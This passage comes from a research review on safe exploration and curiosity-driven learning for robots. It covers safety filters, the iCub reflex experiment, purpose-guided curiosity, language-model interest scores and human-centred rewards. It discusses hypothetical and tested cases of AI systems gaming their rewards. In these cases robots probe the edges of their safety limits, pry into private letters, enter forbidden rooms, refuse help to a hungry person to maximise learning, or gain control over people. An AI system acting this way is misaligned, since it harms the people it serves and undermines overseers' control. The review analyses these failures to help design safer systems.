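Wendl and colleagues also trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car, which received commands 60 times per second. The car had to reach a spot behind three tyres without hitting them. Its cautious policy came from a simulator. Averaged over five training runs, the car ended up earning about twice as much reward as the cautious policy, and it satisfied the safety constraint throughout.

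This is good evidence that the approach can work outside simulation, although tyres, unlike people, don't move. The car's results were compared with those of its starting policy, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the uncertainty bonus.

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) saves time in another way, by replanning from wherever the robot is after each measurement. Its algorithm, SageDynX, sends the robot back to the known safe set only if it finds no informative place to visit.

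### Filters, shields and barriers

Engineers can also leave the learner's policy alone and check each action just before the robot carries it out. A safety filter does this, and replaces any action that it judges unsafe. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, describe several designs:

- A predictive filter simulates the proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre such as braking. It allows the action only if the robot would end up in a safe state.
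- A control barrier function measures the robot's margin from the edge of a known safe set and limits how fast that margin can shrink. If a robot 1 metre from a wall may lose at most 20% of its margin per step, it can move to 0.8 metres, then to 0.64, and will never touch the wall.
- A reachability filter works out in advance the largest set of states in which the robot can stay safe forever. It steps in only when an action would take the robot out of that set.
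- A shield works on a simplified version of the world with a limited number of states, such as a grid of rooms and stairs, and blocks moves that could lead to an unsafe one.

Some safety filters do not need a model of the robot. In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024), Sue, Choudhary and colleagues trained one by reinforcement learning and tested it on a real soft robotic limb, whose movements are hard to model.

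Filters can lead to "arbitrarily bad exploration", according to As and colleagues. Suppose a robot expects to gain 1 bit of information by stepping on the plank, but the filter stops it. The robot learns nothing about the plank, so it still expects to gain 1 bit and could keep trying forever. ActSafe avoids this by ruling out unsafe policies before comparing how much the robot would learn from the rest.

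A designer can also avoid the problem by treating the filter as part of the world that the robot learns about. The robot then learns that trying to step on the plank leaves it where it is, and it soon has nothing more to learn from trying. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) reports that robots trained with a filter in place needed less training data, performed better after training and broke no constraints during it. Their controllers were also less prone to chattering, in which the learner keeps proposing unsafe actions and the filter keeps correcting them.

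Oh and colleagues prove that a safety filter does not limit what an agent can eventually achieve if it prevents every unsafe outcome and never interferes unnecessarily. An algorithm that would find the best policy in an ordinary environment will then find the best safe policy in the filtered one.

Two of the theorem's conditions make it less useful for curious robots. The reward for an action must not change over time, but information gain shrinks as the robot learns. The filter must also be given the largest possible safe set from the start, but ActSafe explores in order to find out what is safe. A filter given a smaller set will block some harmless actions, and the robot may never learn that they are harmless because it cannot try them.

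In tests with a simulated car, a predictive filter prevented every safety violation in two tasks, each run five times. A learned filter allowed some violations, but fewer than either method without a filter. The cars with filters finished with at least as much task reward as the others. When the task was to circle quickly inside a walled square, the predictive filter also sped up learning, probably because the car lost less time to crashes. This filter could rely on the car being safe once it stops, which is not true of a humanoid robot halfway through a step.

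### The iCub and its reflexes

*Curiosity driven reinforcement learning for motion planning on humanoids* (Frank, Leitner and colleagues, 2014) describes an early experiment that combined curiosity with a safety layer on a physical robot, the child-sized humanoid iCub. A learning algorithm chose a target pose, and a controller pulled the joints towards it as a spring would. A geometric model tracked the robot and its surroundings. Whenever part of the body came too close to an obstacle or to the limit of a joint or cable, the model added a force that pushed it away, regardless of what the learner had chosen.

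The intrinsic reward was information gain about where each move would lead. In the first experiment, one arm had 81 poses and 1,296 moves between neighbouring poses. The curious robot tried all the moves in about half the time taken by a learner that always chose the least-tried move available.

The reflexes changed which moves were rewarding for the robot. At the start, its model allowed for two outcomes of each move, reaching the target or staying put. If a reflex pushed the arm into some other pose, the model learned more because the result was new. The table shows the reward for repeating a move whose initial reward was 0.0589.

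| Repetition | Arm reaches the target | Reflex always diverts the arm to the same other pose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0201 | 0.0487 |
| 2 | 0.0095 | 0.0196 |
| 3 | 0.0052 | 0.0103 |

The rewards for diverted moves faded more slowly, so the robot repeated those moves more often. It most often chose moves that ran the arm into its limits.

For the second experiment, Frank and colleagues put the robot in front of a table and used separate learners for the torso and each arm, with no information shared between them. The same arm movement would succeed when the robot sat upright but hit the table when it leaned forward, so the arm's learner could not reliably predict the result. The rewards for these moves faded the most slowly. Over 18,000 moves, which took just over two days, the robot repeatedly leaned forward and touched the table.

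The reflexes protected the robot, which Frank and colleagues warn can break if a controller ignores the cable limits. But they also made the edge of the permitted region the most rewarding place to be, so the robot triggered them far more often than a robot indifferent to that reward would have. Suppose a reflex fails once in 10,000 uses. A robot that triggers it 10 times an hour will have a failure about every 1,000 hours, while one that triggers it 200 times an hour will have one about every 50 hours.

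The effect could be stronger around people. Frank and colleagues point out that the table behaved like a moving obstacle to the arm. A person within reach would also make the arm's movements end in different places, so the person might generate at least as much curiosity reward as the table, though the experiment did not test this. Frank and colleagues expect the robot to behave in the opposite way once it has a task and no longer receives the curiosity reward, because its planner would avoid places where movements often fail.

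### What someone has to supply

These guarantees depend on what people tell the robot before it starts. If the strength of the floor can change by 4 units per metre instead of 2, the robot can count only the next metre as safe after a reading of 10. A robot that uses the wrong figure and walks 2 metres may be standing on boards with a strength of 2. No such limit holds at the edge of an open trapdoor, because the strength drops to zero there at once.

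The model's margins of error must also be right. In the Mars test, Turchetta and colleagues tuned their Gaussian process to make exploration safe and effective, and used narrower margins than their theorem requires. If all the models in ActSafe's ensemble wrongly predicted that a staircase was flat, ActSafe would classify driving onto it as safe and give the robot no reward for studying it from a safe distance first.

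Every method here also needs a safe starting point, whether that is a patch of solid floor, a cautious policy, a supervised warm-up or a working set of reflexes. This requirement is reasonable for a race car with a good simulator but harder to meet in a stranger's home, because a policy that was safe in one kitchen may not be safe in another.

As with penalties and budgets, someone has to define the harm. ActSafe's theorem takes the cost function as given. SOOPER can learn one from experience, but only if something records a cost whenever harm occurs, and many harms go unrecorded. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most addressed physical safety, with less attention to cybersecurity and to social and ethical matters such as trust and data protection. If the cost function counts only collisions, a robot that opens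 drawers and reads letters incurs no cost. ActSafe could class this behaviour as safe, and the reward for information gain would encourage it.

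## Letting human purposes decide what a robot is curious about

A designer who found the robot reading letters could add a penalty for it. The robot would then stop, but unread letters would still be among the most informative things in the house, much as the table stayed rewarding for the iCub despite its reflexes. The designer could instead change the drive itself, so that exploring the letters gives the robot no reward.

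Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, propose steering a robot's curiosity by what people want from it, which they call its purpose. They consider robots that gather knowledge and skills before anyone gives them a task. In a laboratory with a few objects, most of what such a robot learns will be useful later. A house offers far more to learn, so the robot may spend its time on skills nobody needs. It may also explore in ways people find unacceptable, such as searching a personal bag, breaking fragile things while handling them or entering a forbidden room.

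Giving a robot a human purpose helps most by reducing wasted time. A robot with 100 hours to practise and 100 objects can spend one hour on each, or ten hours on each of the ten its user cares about. Unacceptable behaviour is harder to prevent this way, since a robot curious only about fruit might still search a bag for apples.

### Purposes, desires and goals

The framework separates what a person wants, how the robot represents it, and what would satisfy it in a particular place. A person's purpose might be to have fruit sorted into different containers. The robot's internal version of this purpose, called a desire, doesn't specify particular fruits or containers. The robot then has to find goals that satisfy the desire in its current surroundings. In one kitchen the goal might be bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case, and in another, apples in a pot and pears on a plate.

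Needs are desires that the designer builds into the robot, such as keeping its battery charged. Missions are desires that the robot learns from its users, such as sorting fruit. Curiosity also counts as a need, and it can focus on a particular subject. For example, a designer could give the robot a need to collect pictures of fruit to train its image classifier.

Baldassarre and colleagues revised the paper in April 2025 under a new title, *A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework*, with "the Autonomy-Alignment Problem" in the subtitle. The first version dealt mainly with relevance and left the alignment of AI with human values out of scope. The revision is about how a robot can keep learning by itself while its behaviour stays in line with what people want. It defines purposes with negative values, for outcomes the robot should avoid, and allows designers to rank safety needs above missions.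 The first version's five challenges, which included coordinating several robots, are now four: choosing between purposes, aligning the robot's purposes with people's, finding goals in each setting, and becoming competent at them. The revision also mostly replaces "desires" with "robot purposes", although "desires" is clearer because it separates the robot's version of a wish from the person's own.

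### How a purpose can get lost

A desire is aligned with a purpose if the same states of the world satisfy both. Suppose a user wants apples separated from pears, and the bowl holds six red apples, four green apples and five green pears. A robot that has learned to sort by colour puts the six red apples in one container and the nine green fruits in the other. It records a success, although four apples are with the pears, and it cannot detect the mistake from its own observations.

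Baldassarre and colleagues describe three ways to give a robot the right desire. A designer can build the desire in, but may describe the purpose inaccurately. A user can state it in words, but words are ambiguous and the robot may need a lot of feedback to interpret them. The robot can also infer the desire from examples, but a few examples rarely determine the rule. If a user demonstrates sorting with red apples and green pears, for example, the robot can't tell whether to sort by colour or by kind of fruit.

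A robot with the right desire still has to connect that desire to the objects in front of it. Baldassarre and colleagues call this the grounding problem. The robot must recognise the objects, decide which count as fruit and which as containers, and work out which arrangements would satisfy the desire. For example, it might sort the fruit into somebody's handbag because a handbag is a container.

How much such an error matters depends on what the user asked for. The user may only need the robot to produce one suitable arrangement reliably, or may want it to master all of them so that it is ready for any later request. In the second case, Baldassarre and colleagues measure success by the robot's average competence over every state that fits the purpose. If there are four arrangements and the robot succeeds at them 90%, 90%, 20% and 0% of the time, it scores 50%. A robot that needs only one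 arrangement may never use the handbag, but one that has to master them all would practise putting fruit there until it was good at it.

### What PILLAR-Robots built and tested

The purpose framework is a theory with imagined examples. PILLAR-Robots, the EU project that helped fund it, set out to build robots that work this way. The project ran from October 2022 to September 2026, according to ISTC, the Italian research institute where Baldassarre works. It aimed for technology readiness level 5, at which engineers validate a technology in conditions close to real use, according to *Purposeful Intrinsically motivated Lifelong Learning Autonomous Robots*, a progress report on the EU research site CORDIS. ISTC's *PILLAR-Robots* lists food processing, educational entertainment, and industry and retail as applications, and includes an assessment of the ethical, economic and legal effects. These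 aims are not evidence that the approach works.

Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025), in *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, did test part of the idea, in simulation. They started from LEXA, a system that explores where an ensemble of predictors disagrees, much as Plan2Explore does, and then practises reaching situations it has seen before. Their version takes a spoken purpose, such as "Learn to manipulate blue objects". An object detector lists what is on the table, and a language model chooses the objects that matter for the purpose. The robot's arm starts each attempt near one of these objects. Its reward has three equally weighted parts:

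- the disagreement between the predictors
- 1 if the gripper is within 15 cm of a relevant object, and 0 otherwise
- 1 if a relevant object is at least 5 cm above its starting height, and 0 otherwise

Cartoni and colleagues tested their method on a simulated arm with three cubes and two boxes within reach. The 24 test goals included adopting a posture, pushing a cube and putting one in a box. With a cube named in the purpose, the method did much better than LEXA and their reimplementation of ALAN, a later system that rewards changes in the surroundings. It learned to pick up that cube and put it in the right box, which neither of the others began to learn. It lost some performance on unrelated tasks. Most conditions had only three training runs, and Cartoni and colleagues left tests on physical robots to future work.

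The experiment supports the claim that a stated purpose can focus a robot's learning, but it did not test whether a purpose can keep a robot away from something. The red cube was never relevant, but the robot was never told to avoid it either. If a user had asked the robot to leave the cube alone, the language model could have omitted it from the list. That would have removed the two bonuses, but the robot would still have earned the disagreement reward for exploring the cube.

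The two bonuses also differ from curiosity because they never fade. A robot that has learned everything about the blue cube can still earn both by holding it in the air.

### Asking a model what is interesting

Cartoni and colleagues used a language model to choose objects. Other researchers have asked such models to judge what is worth exploring. In *SENSEI*, Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4, which accepts images as well as text. They showed it pairs of images from a simulated robot at a desk and asked which was more interesting. Their prompt defined interesting as holding an object, pushing things, pressing buttons, opening the drawer or having objects in an unusual arrangement such as a stack. A robot merely stretching its arm did not count as interesting.

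A reward based on these answers is not intrinsic by Berlyne's criterion, because it depends on what the images mean. A reward that does not depend on meaning cannot distinguish a letter from a newspaper, so the reward in any method that directs curiosity by human purposes cannot be intrinsic in this sense.

GPT-4 cannot evaluate every moment of a robot's practice, so Sancaktar and colleagues trained a small network to reproduce GPT-4's preferences as a score. The robot's world model learned to predict this score, so the robot could evaluate situations it had predicted but not reached. When the score is below roughly the top quarter of recent values, the desk robot earns reward only for reaching more interesting situations. Once the score is in the top quarter, most of the reward comes from disagreement between predictors, so the robot tries new things from there.

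In a million steps of exploration, the robot interacted more with most of the objects than robots using Plan2Explore or Random Network Distillation did. The robot using Plan2Explore mostly stretched its arm. These results come from three runs per method. In a separate test in MiniHack, a dungeon game, a world model learned from 500,000 steps of this exploration helped an agent learn to find a key and leave through a locked door. A standard learning algorithm without a world model needed more than 20 million steps of practice to learn this, and the agent with the world model needed roughly a hundredth as many.

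Neither part of the reward was enough by itself. In another dungeon task, an agent rewarded only for interestingness found the key, went to the locked chest and hovered beside it, because being there with the key scored highly and opening the chest ended the game. Fixed weights for the two parts did not work well either. Sancaktar and colleagues tried six combinations, and none outperformed the switching rule. When interestingness had a large weight, the robot spent most of its time on the drawer, the buttons and one block.

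GPT-4's judgements were also noisy. Sancaktar and colleagues had two versions of GPT-4 judge 200,000 pairs, each version from a different camera angle, and kept only the 69.7% of pairs on which the answers agreed. The robot interacted with objects more often when a hand-written rule replaced GPT-4. In the dungeon game, GPT-4 sometimes refused to judge an image because of its content rules. The researchers suspected that it mistook the horns on a character's helmet for satanic imagery, so they replaced the character with a tourist in a Hawaiian shirt.

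They suggest that more meaningful exploration could also be safer, since aimless movements can cause damage, but they did not test this. There is some reason for doubt, because their definition of interesting includes pushing objects around, and several of the simulator's tasks reward knocking a block off the desk. If the blocks were wine glasses, the same prompt would still favour a picture of the robot pushing one. In another test, GPT-4 had to work out for itself what would be interesting, and its list included moving the arm "without knocking over objects". This is encouraging, but a score for a single image may not reflect how hard the robot is pushing or what is about to fall.

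*Imagine, Verify, Execute* (Lee, Ekpo and colleagues, 2025) adds a check before the robot acts. The system uses GPT-4o to describe the objects on a table and their arrangement, propose an arrangement the robot has not seen, and plan how to produce it using a fixed library of skills. In a separate step, GPT-4o predicts the result and rejects plans that look impossible or unstable. In one example, it rejects a plan to put a cup on a full tray and suggests removing a block first.

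Lee and colleagues tested the system in simulation and on a real tabletop. The states it visited had 4.1 to 7.8 times the entropy of those visited by robots exploring through reinforcement learning. For example, raising entropy from 1 bit to 4 bits means going from two equally common states to sixteen. The system's arrangements were 82% to 122% as varied as those produced by expert humans. Robots trained on its data did about as well as robots trained on human demonstrations, or better.

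These figures measure variety, not damage. The check is useful because it comes before the action, and a badly placed cup is a hazard. However, the same model proposes and checks the plans, so if it mistakes a glass for plastic when proposing a plan, it may repeat the mistake when checking it. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes than GPT-4o. But even an accurate check for novelty, feasibility and stability could still approve a plan to empty a handbag onto the table.

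### Costs that learning cannot change

Yann LeCun's 2022 position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes making part of a machine's motivation permanent. The agent uses a world model to predict the results of different plans and chooses the plan with the lowest predicted cost. Part of that cost is built in, and learning cannot alter it. For a robot, the built-in part could penalize damage, low power and excessive force, and include social terms such as a cost for people's pain. It can also include curiosity, to give the world model more varied experience. A second part of the cost, the critic, learns to predict built-in costs further in the future.

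In the purpose framework, the built-in costs are needs. Making them permanent guards against drift, because the robot could not come to value breaking things, even after years of learning. But a badly written cost would also stay in place until someone rebuilt the robot.

Curiosity can still outweigh a permanent cost, because LeCun's formula multiplies each cost by a weight before adding them together, and another part of the system changes the weights to suit the current task. If a collision has a cost of 5 but a weight of 0.1, it counts for only 0.5, so a discovery worth 1 outweighs it. To make a permanent cost work as a safeguard, a designer would also have to set a fixed minimum for its weight.

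The paper describes a design and does not report experiments with a complete system. In November 2025, LeCun announced that he was leaving Meta to found a company that would continue this line of research.

### Who sets the purpose, and who corrects it

Baldassarre and colleagues illustrate how a user can correct a robot's priorities with a hypothetical robot that needs to recharge and has a mission to visit a person during the day. The user gives the mission a priority of 10, while recharging has a priority of 2, so the robot keeps visiting and risks running out of power. It also sometimes disturbs the person's sleep at night. The user then lowers the mission's priority to 5 and gives night visits a negative value. In the remaining imagined trials, the robot recharges when it needs to and leaves the person alone at night.

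The new priorities would not be enough by themselves to make the robot recharge. If a visit has a value of 1, it counts for 5 after weighting, so the robot will recharge only if the value of recharging rises above 2.5 as the battery runs down. If both values ran from 0 to 1, the robot would still choose visiting every time, so a user who adjusts the priorities also needs to know how the values are scaled.

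The correction works in this story because the user notices the problem and the harm is minor. If a robot had the wrong idea of what is fragile, the first sign might be a broken vase. Curiosity makes such errors more likely because it leads the robot to handle more objects. Suppose a robot correctly judges whether an object is fragile 99% of the time. If it handles only the 20 objects its task requires, it has an 18% chance of misjudging at least one. If curiosity leads it to handle all 500 objects in the house, the chance is over 99%.

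A robot can also create its own missions to support the ones it already has. Baldassarre and colleagues give the example of learning to open doors to move around a house. This skill is useful for a robot that visits people, but the robot could also use it to enter a forbidden room.

The personal bag poses a different problem because it may belong to a visitor who is neither the robot's designer nor its user. The framework allows a robot to serve several people and to change its priorities between users. It does not specify whose purpose should take priority when they conflict, or how to account for the wishes of someone who has never spoken to the robot. A designer could build in a need to leave strangers' belongings alone, but would then be deciding on the visitor's behalf.

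### Ranking a prohibition against a drive

A robot with several desires needs a rule for choosing between them. Romero, Bellas and Duro, in *An Autonomous Drive Balancing Strategy for the Design of Purpose*, treat the balancing of drives as part of designing a robot's purpose. Baldassarre and colleagues describe several possible rules:

- Add up the values of all desires, each multiplied by its priority.
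- Choose a desire at random, with a higher probability for those that have a higher value times priority.
- Rank the desires strictly, so that the robot must satisfy those at the top before it pursues the others.

For the random choice, the probability of choosing desire i is

exp(β πᵢ Uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β πⱼ Uⱼ),

where U is the desire's current value, π is its priority and β sets how strongly the choice favours the highest product.

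Suppose the robot is outside a forbidden room. Staying out has a value of 1 and a priority of 5, curiosity has a priority of 1, and β is 1. The table shows what happens as the room becomes more interesting.

| Value of exploring the room | Weighted sum | Random choice | Strict ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stays out | 1.8% chance of entering | Stays out |
| 4 | Stays out | 27% chance of entering | Stays out |
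| 6 | Enters | 73% chance of entering | Stays out |

Random choice is unsuitable for enforcing a prohibition. Even when the room is barely interesting, a robot that passes the door 100 times has an 84% chance of entering at least once. The weighted sum works only until curiosity outweighs the prohibition, and a designer can rarely predict how much a robot will find to learn in a room it has never entered.

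Only the strict ranking gives a prohibition that holds however strong the drive becomes. Salge and Polani's objection to strict rankings, that the robot would never finish with the first item, applies to quantities the robot has to maximise. The robot can fully satisfy a requirement to stay out of a room and still have time for other things. A designer who wants a strict ranking should therefore write the items at the top as limits.

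The robot can still break a prohibition by mistake, because it may misidentify a room. If it is 99.9% sure that a door leads to the kitchen, a rule against any chance of entering the forbidden room would keep it in the hallway. Someone therefore has to decide how much doubt is acceptable, as with the safety methods that set a limit on risk.

Steering a robot's curiosity is most useful alongside a limit on where the robot may go. If the limit is the only safeguard, the robot can still earn reward by testing doors it is unsure about, and each test is another chance for a mistake. Removing the curiosity reward for anything that might be the forbidden room takes away that reason to go near it. The two safeguards may share a weakness, however, because a robot that fails to recognise the room won't apply the limit and will still collect the reward.

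Prohibitions can also conflict. If someone falls and calls for help inside the forbidden room, a robot that ranks privacy above preventing injury will stay outside. A designer could rank preventing injury higher, but a robot with a poor model of people might then mistake a loud television for a cry for help and go in.

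## Applying the measures to the person instead of the robot

A robot that mistakes a loud television for a cry for help knows too little about people, but a general drive to learn gives it no more reason to study them than to study a drawer. Salge and Polani derived protective and responsive behavior from empowerment by computing it for the person and for the link from the person's actions to the robot's sensors. Designers can adapt other drives in a similar way, by rewarding a machine for what a person learns or for what it learns about that person's wishes. Researchers have tested both kinds of reward with people, but mostly for teaching and for learning preferences, and safety was a secondary concern.

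### A pupil's learning progress

Some tutoring software chooses exercises by how fast the pupil is improving. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Clement, Lopes and colleagues, 2013) introduces an algorithm of this kind, ZPDES. It compares two successive windows of attempts, as a robot's measure of learning progress does, but counts correct answers instead of errors. A pupil who goes from one right answer in four to three in four has made progress of 0.5. The algorithm keeps a running average of this progress for each type of exercise and chooses types with a higher average more often. It also chooses some types at random to keep checking the rest. Short windows make the estimate noisy, as they do for robots.

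ZPDES chooses exercises only from a range that widens as the pupil succeeds, much as a safe set expands. A teaching expert specifies which exercises must come before which. Clement and colleagues wanted to spare pupils sudden jumps from easy to hard exercises. They also decided against using random exercises as a comparison, because these led to too many errors and teachers would not accept them.

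A trial of the software involved 400 children aged 7 and 8 in 11 French schools. The software let pupils practise arithmetic by paying for objects and giving change. Each class had a group using the ZPDES algorithm, a group following an expert's fixed sequence, a group using an algorithm with a more detailed model of the pupil's skills, and a control group without the software. On the hardest type of exercise, giving change for two objects, pupils reached an average level of 1.05 with ZPDES and 0.14 with the fixed sequence. On the easiest type, buying one object, they reached 2.79 with ZPDES and 5.42 with the fixed sequence. None of the ZPDES pupils completed the top level of the easiest type, compared with 75% of those who followed the fixed sequence, because ZPDES had moved them on to exercises where they were progressing faster.

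These levels are weak evidence of learning, since the software decided which exercises each pupil saw. A later trial with 265 pupils of the same age used a common test before and after four sessions. *Improved Performances and Motivation in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Clément, Sauzéon and colleagues, 2024) reports that scores out of 20 rose from 6.83 to 8.36 with a fixed sequence and from 6.74 to 9.38 with ZPDES. The extra gain of about 1.1 points is modest, but a randomised trial in real classrooms is stronger evidence than most of the drives in robotics have.

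The evidence that pupils enjoyed ZPDES more is weaker. Some pupils in each group could choose which objects appeared in the exercises, without changing the difficulty. These pupils reported feeling better during the sessions, whichever method set their exercises. Choice also appeared to increase learning with ZPDES and reduce it with the fixed sequence, though this result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Neither the algorithm nor the choice had a significant effect on answers to a separate motivation questionnaire. A tutor that maximises learning progress can therefore teach well without making the experience more pleasant.

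### Questions about what a person wants

Information gain can also be applied to people, with what someone wants as the unknown. For example, the robot that has seen only red apples sorted from green pears might give equal odds to the person wanting them sorted by colour or by kind of fruit. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) values a question by its expected information gain about the person's preference. This is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's uncertainty when answering, with the latter averaged over the preferences they might have.

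| Question | Robot's uncertainty (bits) | Person's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a red apple go with the red apples or the pears? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Should the pear container stand here or one millimetre to the left? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Does a green apple go with the red apples or the pears? | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only the question about the green apple is useful. If people answer such questions correctly nine times out of ten, the answer still provides 0.53 bits of information.

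In 2017, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues proposed an earlier method, volume removal, which selects the question whose answer should rule out the most possible preferences. Bıyık and colleagues prove that two identical options get the highest possible score under this method, so the one-millimetre question scores as high as the one about the green apple. In their example, a robot asks whether it should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, which nobody could answer reliably.

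The method can also subtract a penalty for each question, to account for things like the person's time, and it stops asking when no remaining question is expected to provide more information than its penalty. Suppose the penalty is 0.3 bits. The robot asks about the green apple because it expects to gain 0.53 bits from the answer. A second question of the same kind would add only about 0.21 bits, so the robot stops and accepts a 10% chance of having the wrong rule. That risk is reasonable for sorting fruit, but the designer would have to set the penalty much lower if the question were whether the user is allergic to something.

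Bıyık and colleagues tested the method with 15 people in two simulated tasks, driving and tossing objects into baskets, and with 12 people on a Fetch, a one-armed robot on wheels. For each task, participants answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each question. They found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions. The samples are small, and the method relies on a model of how people choose that may not fit a particular user.

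*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) combines such questions with demonstrations. The robot first makes a rough estimate of the person's preferences by watching them do the task, then asks questions to refine it.

Conversational systems have used similar rewards. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025) rewards a language model for predicting more accurately what type of user it is talking to. In tutoring conversations, the model learned to ask about the user's type in its first turn, which the standard version did not. Another reward in the same study depended on the model's certainty, so a confident mistake would earn as much as a correct answer. Rewarding accuracy avoids this problem but requires knowing the user's real type during training.

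A robot can avoid some risky experiments by asking questions. For example, it can ask whether a vase is fragile instead of handling it to find out.

### Predictive information and how people see the robot

Predictive information, or how much earlier observations reveal about later ones, is

PI = I(S_past; S_future) = H(S_future) − H(S_future | S_past).

A robot facing a blank wall has no predictive information, because its readings never vary. A robot watching static also has none, because past readings don't help it predict the next. A robot that keeps turning through four different views in a fixed order has 2 bits, because it can predict each view from the one before. Maximising predictive information therefore favours movement that is varied but predictable.

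Salge and Polani both helped test how people perceive a robot with this drive. In *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (Scheunemann, Salge and colleagues, 2020), 24 people each spent about five minutes with each of two versions of a small spherical robot on a walled table. They had to work out whether the two versions behaved differently, and could nudge or block the robot with a wand. One version kept adapting its neural networks to increase predictive information. The other used fixed networks that the same drive had shaped beforehand.

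Participants rated the adapting robot as warmer, by a median of 0.83 points on a seven-point scale (p = 0.007). They also liked it more and found it more lifelike, but saw no difference in competence. Since the drive had shaped both robots, the study tests the effect of continuing to adapt, not of having the drive. The robots also moved differently. The adapting one controlled its motors directly and could wobble or reverse, while a balancing program kept the other mostly upright and moving forward. Scheunemann and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain why the adapting robot seemed more lifelike, though they think the drive was the main reason it seemed warmer.

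Their preliminary study, *Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (Scheunemann, Salge and Dautenhahn, 2019), reveals more about safety. One side of the table was open, and participants had to use their hands to keep the robot from falling off. The adapting robot could not sense the edge. When it drove towards participants, they judged it "suicidal" rather than thinking it was approaching them. They rated it as less intelligent than the robot that did not adapt, but warmer, although the difference in warmth was not statistically significant.

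Psychologists link perceived warmth to trust, so a robot that seems warm without being any safer could be a hazard. Someone might trust it near a staircase it cannot detect.

### Which drives could do which job

The table compares the drives with the three functions Salge and Polani wanted from empowerment. "Tested" means someone has run a relevant experiment, whatever the result. "Derivable only" means the function can be derived from the formula, but this report cites no test of it.

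| Drive | Self-preservation | Protection of the person | Responsiveness to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Tested in a game: the agent learned to dodge enemies | Derivable only, by keeping the person's surprise low | Derivable only, by responding predictably |
| Information gain | Tested in simulation: agents often died in lava | Proposed by Elon Musk | Tested with people, through questions about preferences |
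| Learning progress | Tested in simulation: no clear advantage near lava | Derivable only | Tested with pupils, through exercises that follow their answers |
| Predictive information | Tested by accident, at a table edge the robot could not sense | Derivable only | Derivable only; the studies measured warmth |
| Empowerment | Tested in simulation, and on a robot as a map | Tested in simulations and games | Tested in simulation |

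The column for protecting people is the weakest. For example, suppose a person keeps a cup on one of eight shelves and always finds it there. A robot that maximised the person's surprise could move the cup to a random shelf every night. Finding it would then give the person 3 bits of surprise every morning, just as a noisy television keeps surprising a curious robot.

Minimising the person's surprise is better, since the robot would leave the cup alone and avoid sudden movements. But the person would be least surprised in a dark, silent room, so the robot would also have a reason to keep visitors and news away. The measure makes sense as a limit on how much the robot itself may startle someone, but minimising it as far as possible favours confining the person.

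A person's learning progress is safer to maximise, but it can still burden them. Suppose someone with a weak grip manages to open a jar 40% of the time and could reach 60% with practice. If the robot opens every jar, the person makes no progress, so a robot rewarded for their progress would refuse to help even when they were hungry. It might also leave an icy path untreated, since people who rarely walk on ice have a lot to learn about it. The robot would have some reason to prevent serious injuries, because they usually interrupt learning, but it might have no reason to prevent a few bruises.

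Educational researchers have met milder forms of this problem. *How Learner Control and Explainable Learning Analytics on Skill Mastery Shape Student* (2024) notes that tutoring systems limit learners' agency when they select the exercises, and that letting learners help choose them can improve learning. *A Personalized and Adaptive Intelligent Tutoring System for Psychomotor Learning* (2026) treats progress as one aim alongside a suitable workload and realistic self-confidence, and adjusts the weight of each as the learner develops. For a household robot, I would add a firmer rule that it must always open the jar when the person asks.

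Rewarding a robot for information gain about a person raises privacy concerns, which depend largely on the unknown the designer chooses. A robot rewarded only for learning how its user sorts fruit runs out of reward after a few questions. If it is rewarded for learning anything about the user, it can also earn reward from diaries, medical letters and overheard calls, and the supply hardly ever runs out.

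A penalty on questions, meant to keep the robot from bothering people, can lead it to pry even when what it wants to learn is narrow. Asking about the green apple is worth 0.53 bits minus a penalty of 0.3, or 0.23. If reading the user's letters would reveal 0.4 bits about their habits and the designer has set no penalty for it, the robot scores higher by reading the letters. The designer can prevent this by limiting the sources the robot may learn from, with the user's consent.

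Rewarding a robot for what the person learns about it may help more than rewarding it for what it learns about the person. The robot would then have a reason to make its plans easy to read, and it would not need to know anything private to do so.

Predictive information fails to account for who is in control. A person strapped into a carousel that shows four views in a fixed order has 2 bits of predictive information but zero empowerment, because nothing they do changes what they see.

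### Human empowerment has faults of its own

The carousel is a good argument for human empowerment, because the straps would reduce it. But it is doubtful that human empowerment should be maximised, even apart from the short horizon and the need for a model of the person.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines what happens to a bystander when an assistant maximises one user's empowerment. In 106 of 110 simulated layouts, the bystander lost empowerment. Maximising the sum of both people's empowerment instead raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, the user earned less reward than before and the bystander earned more. The layouts were variations on one task, fetching a key and reaching a goal, so the proportions are weak evidence of how often this would happen in a home. But the results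 do show that protecting one person can leave another worse off, even when the assistant isn't designed to harm anyone.

The other measures don't solve this problem either. A robot that has learned exactly how one user likes the kitchen may arrange it in a way everyone else in the house dislikes. A tutor that maximises one child's progress doesn't account for whether that child is keeping the others from the tablet.

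It also matters whose influence the robot maximises. In the dungeon game, the companion avoided narrow corridors because they reduced its own options. It followed the player through them once it was also rewarded for its influence on what the player perceived. Salge and Polani still prefer to reward the person's influence on the robot, because rewarding the robot's influence on the person gives the robot a reason to take control away from them.

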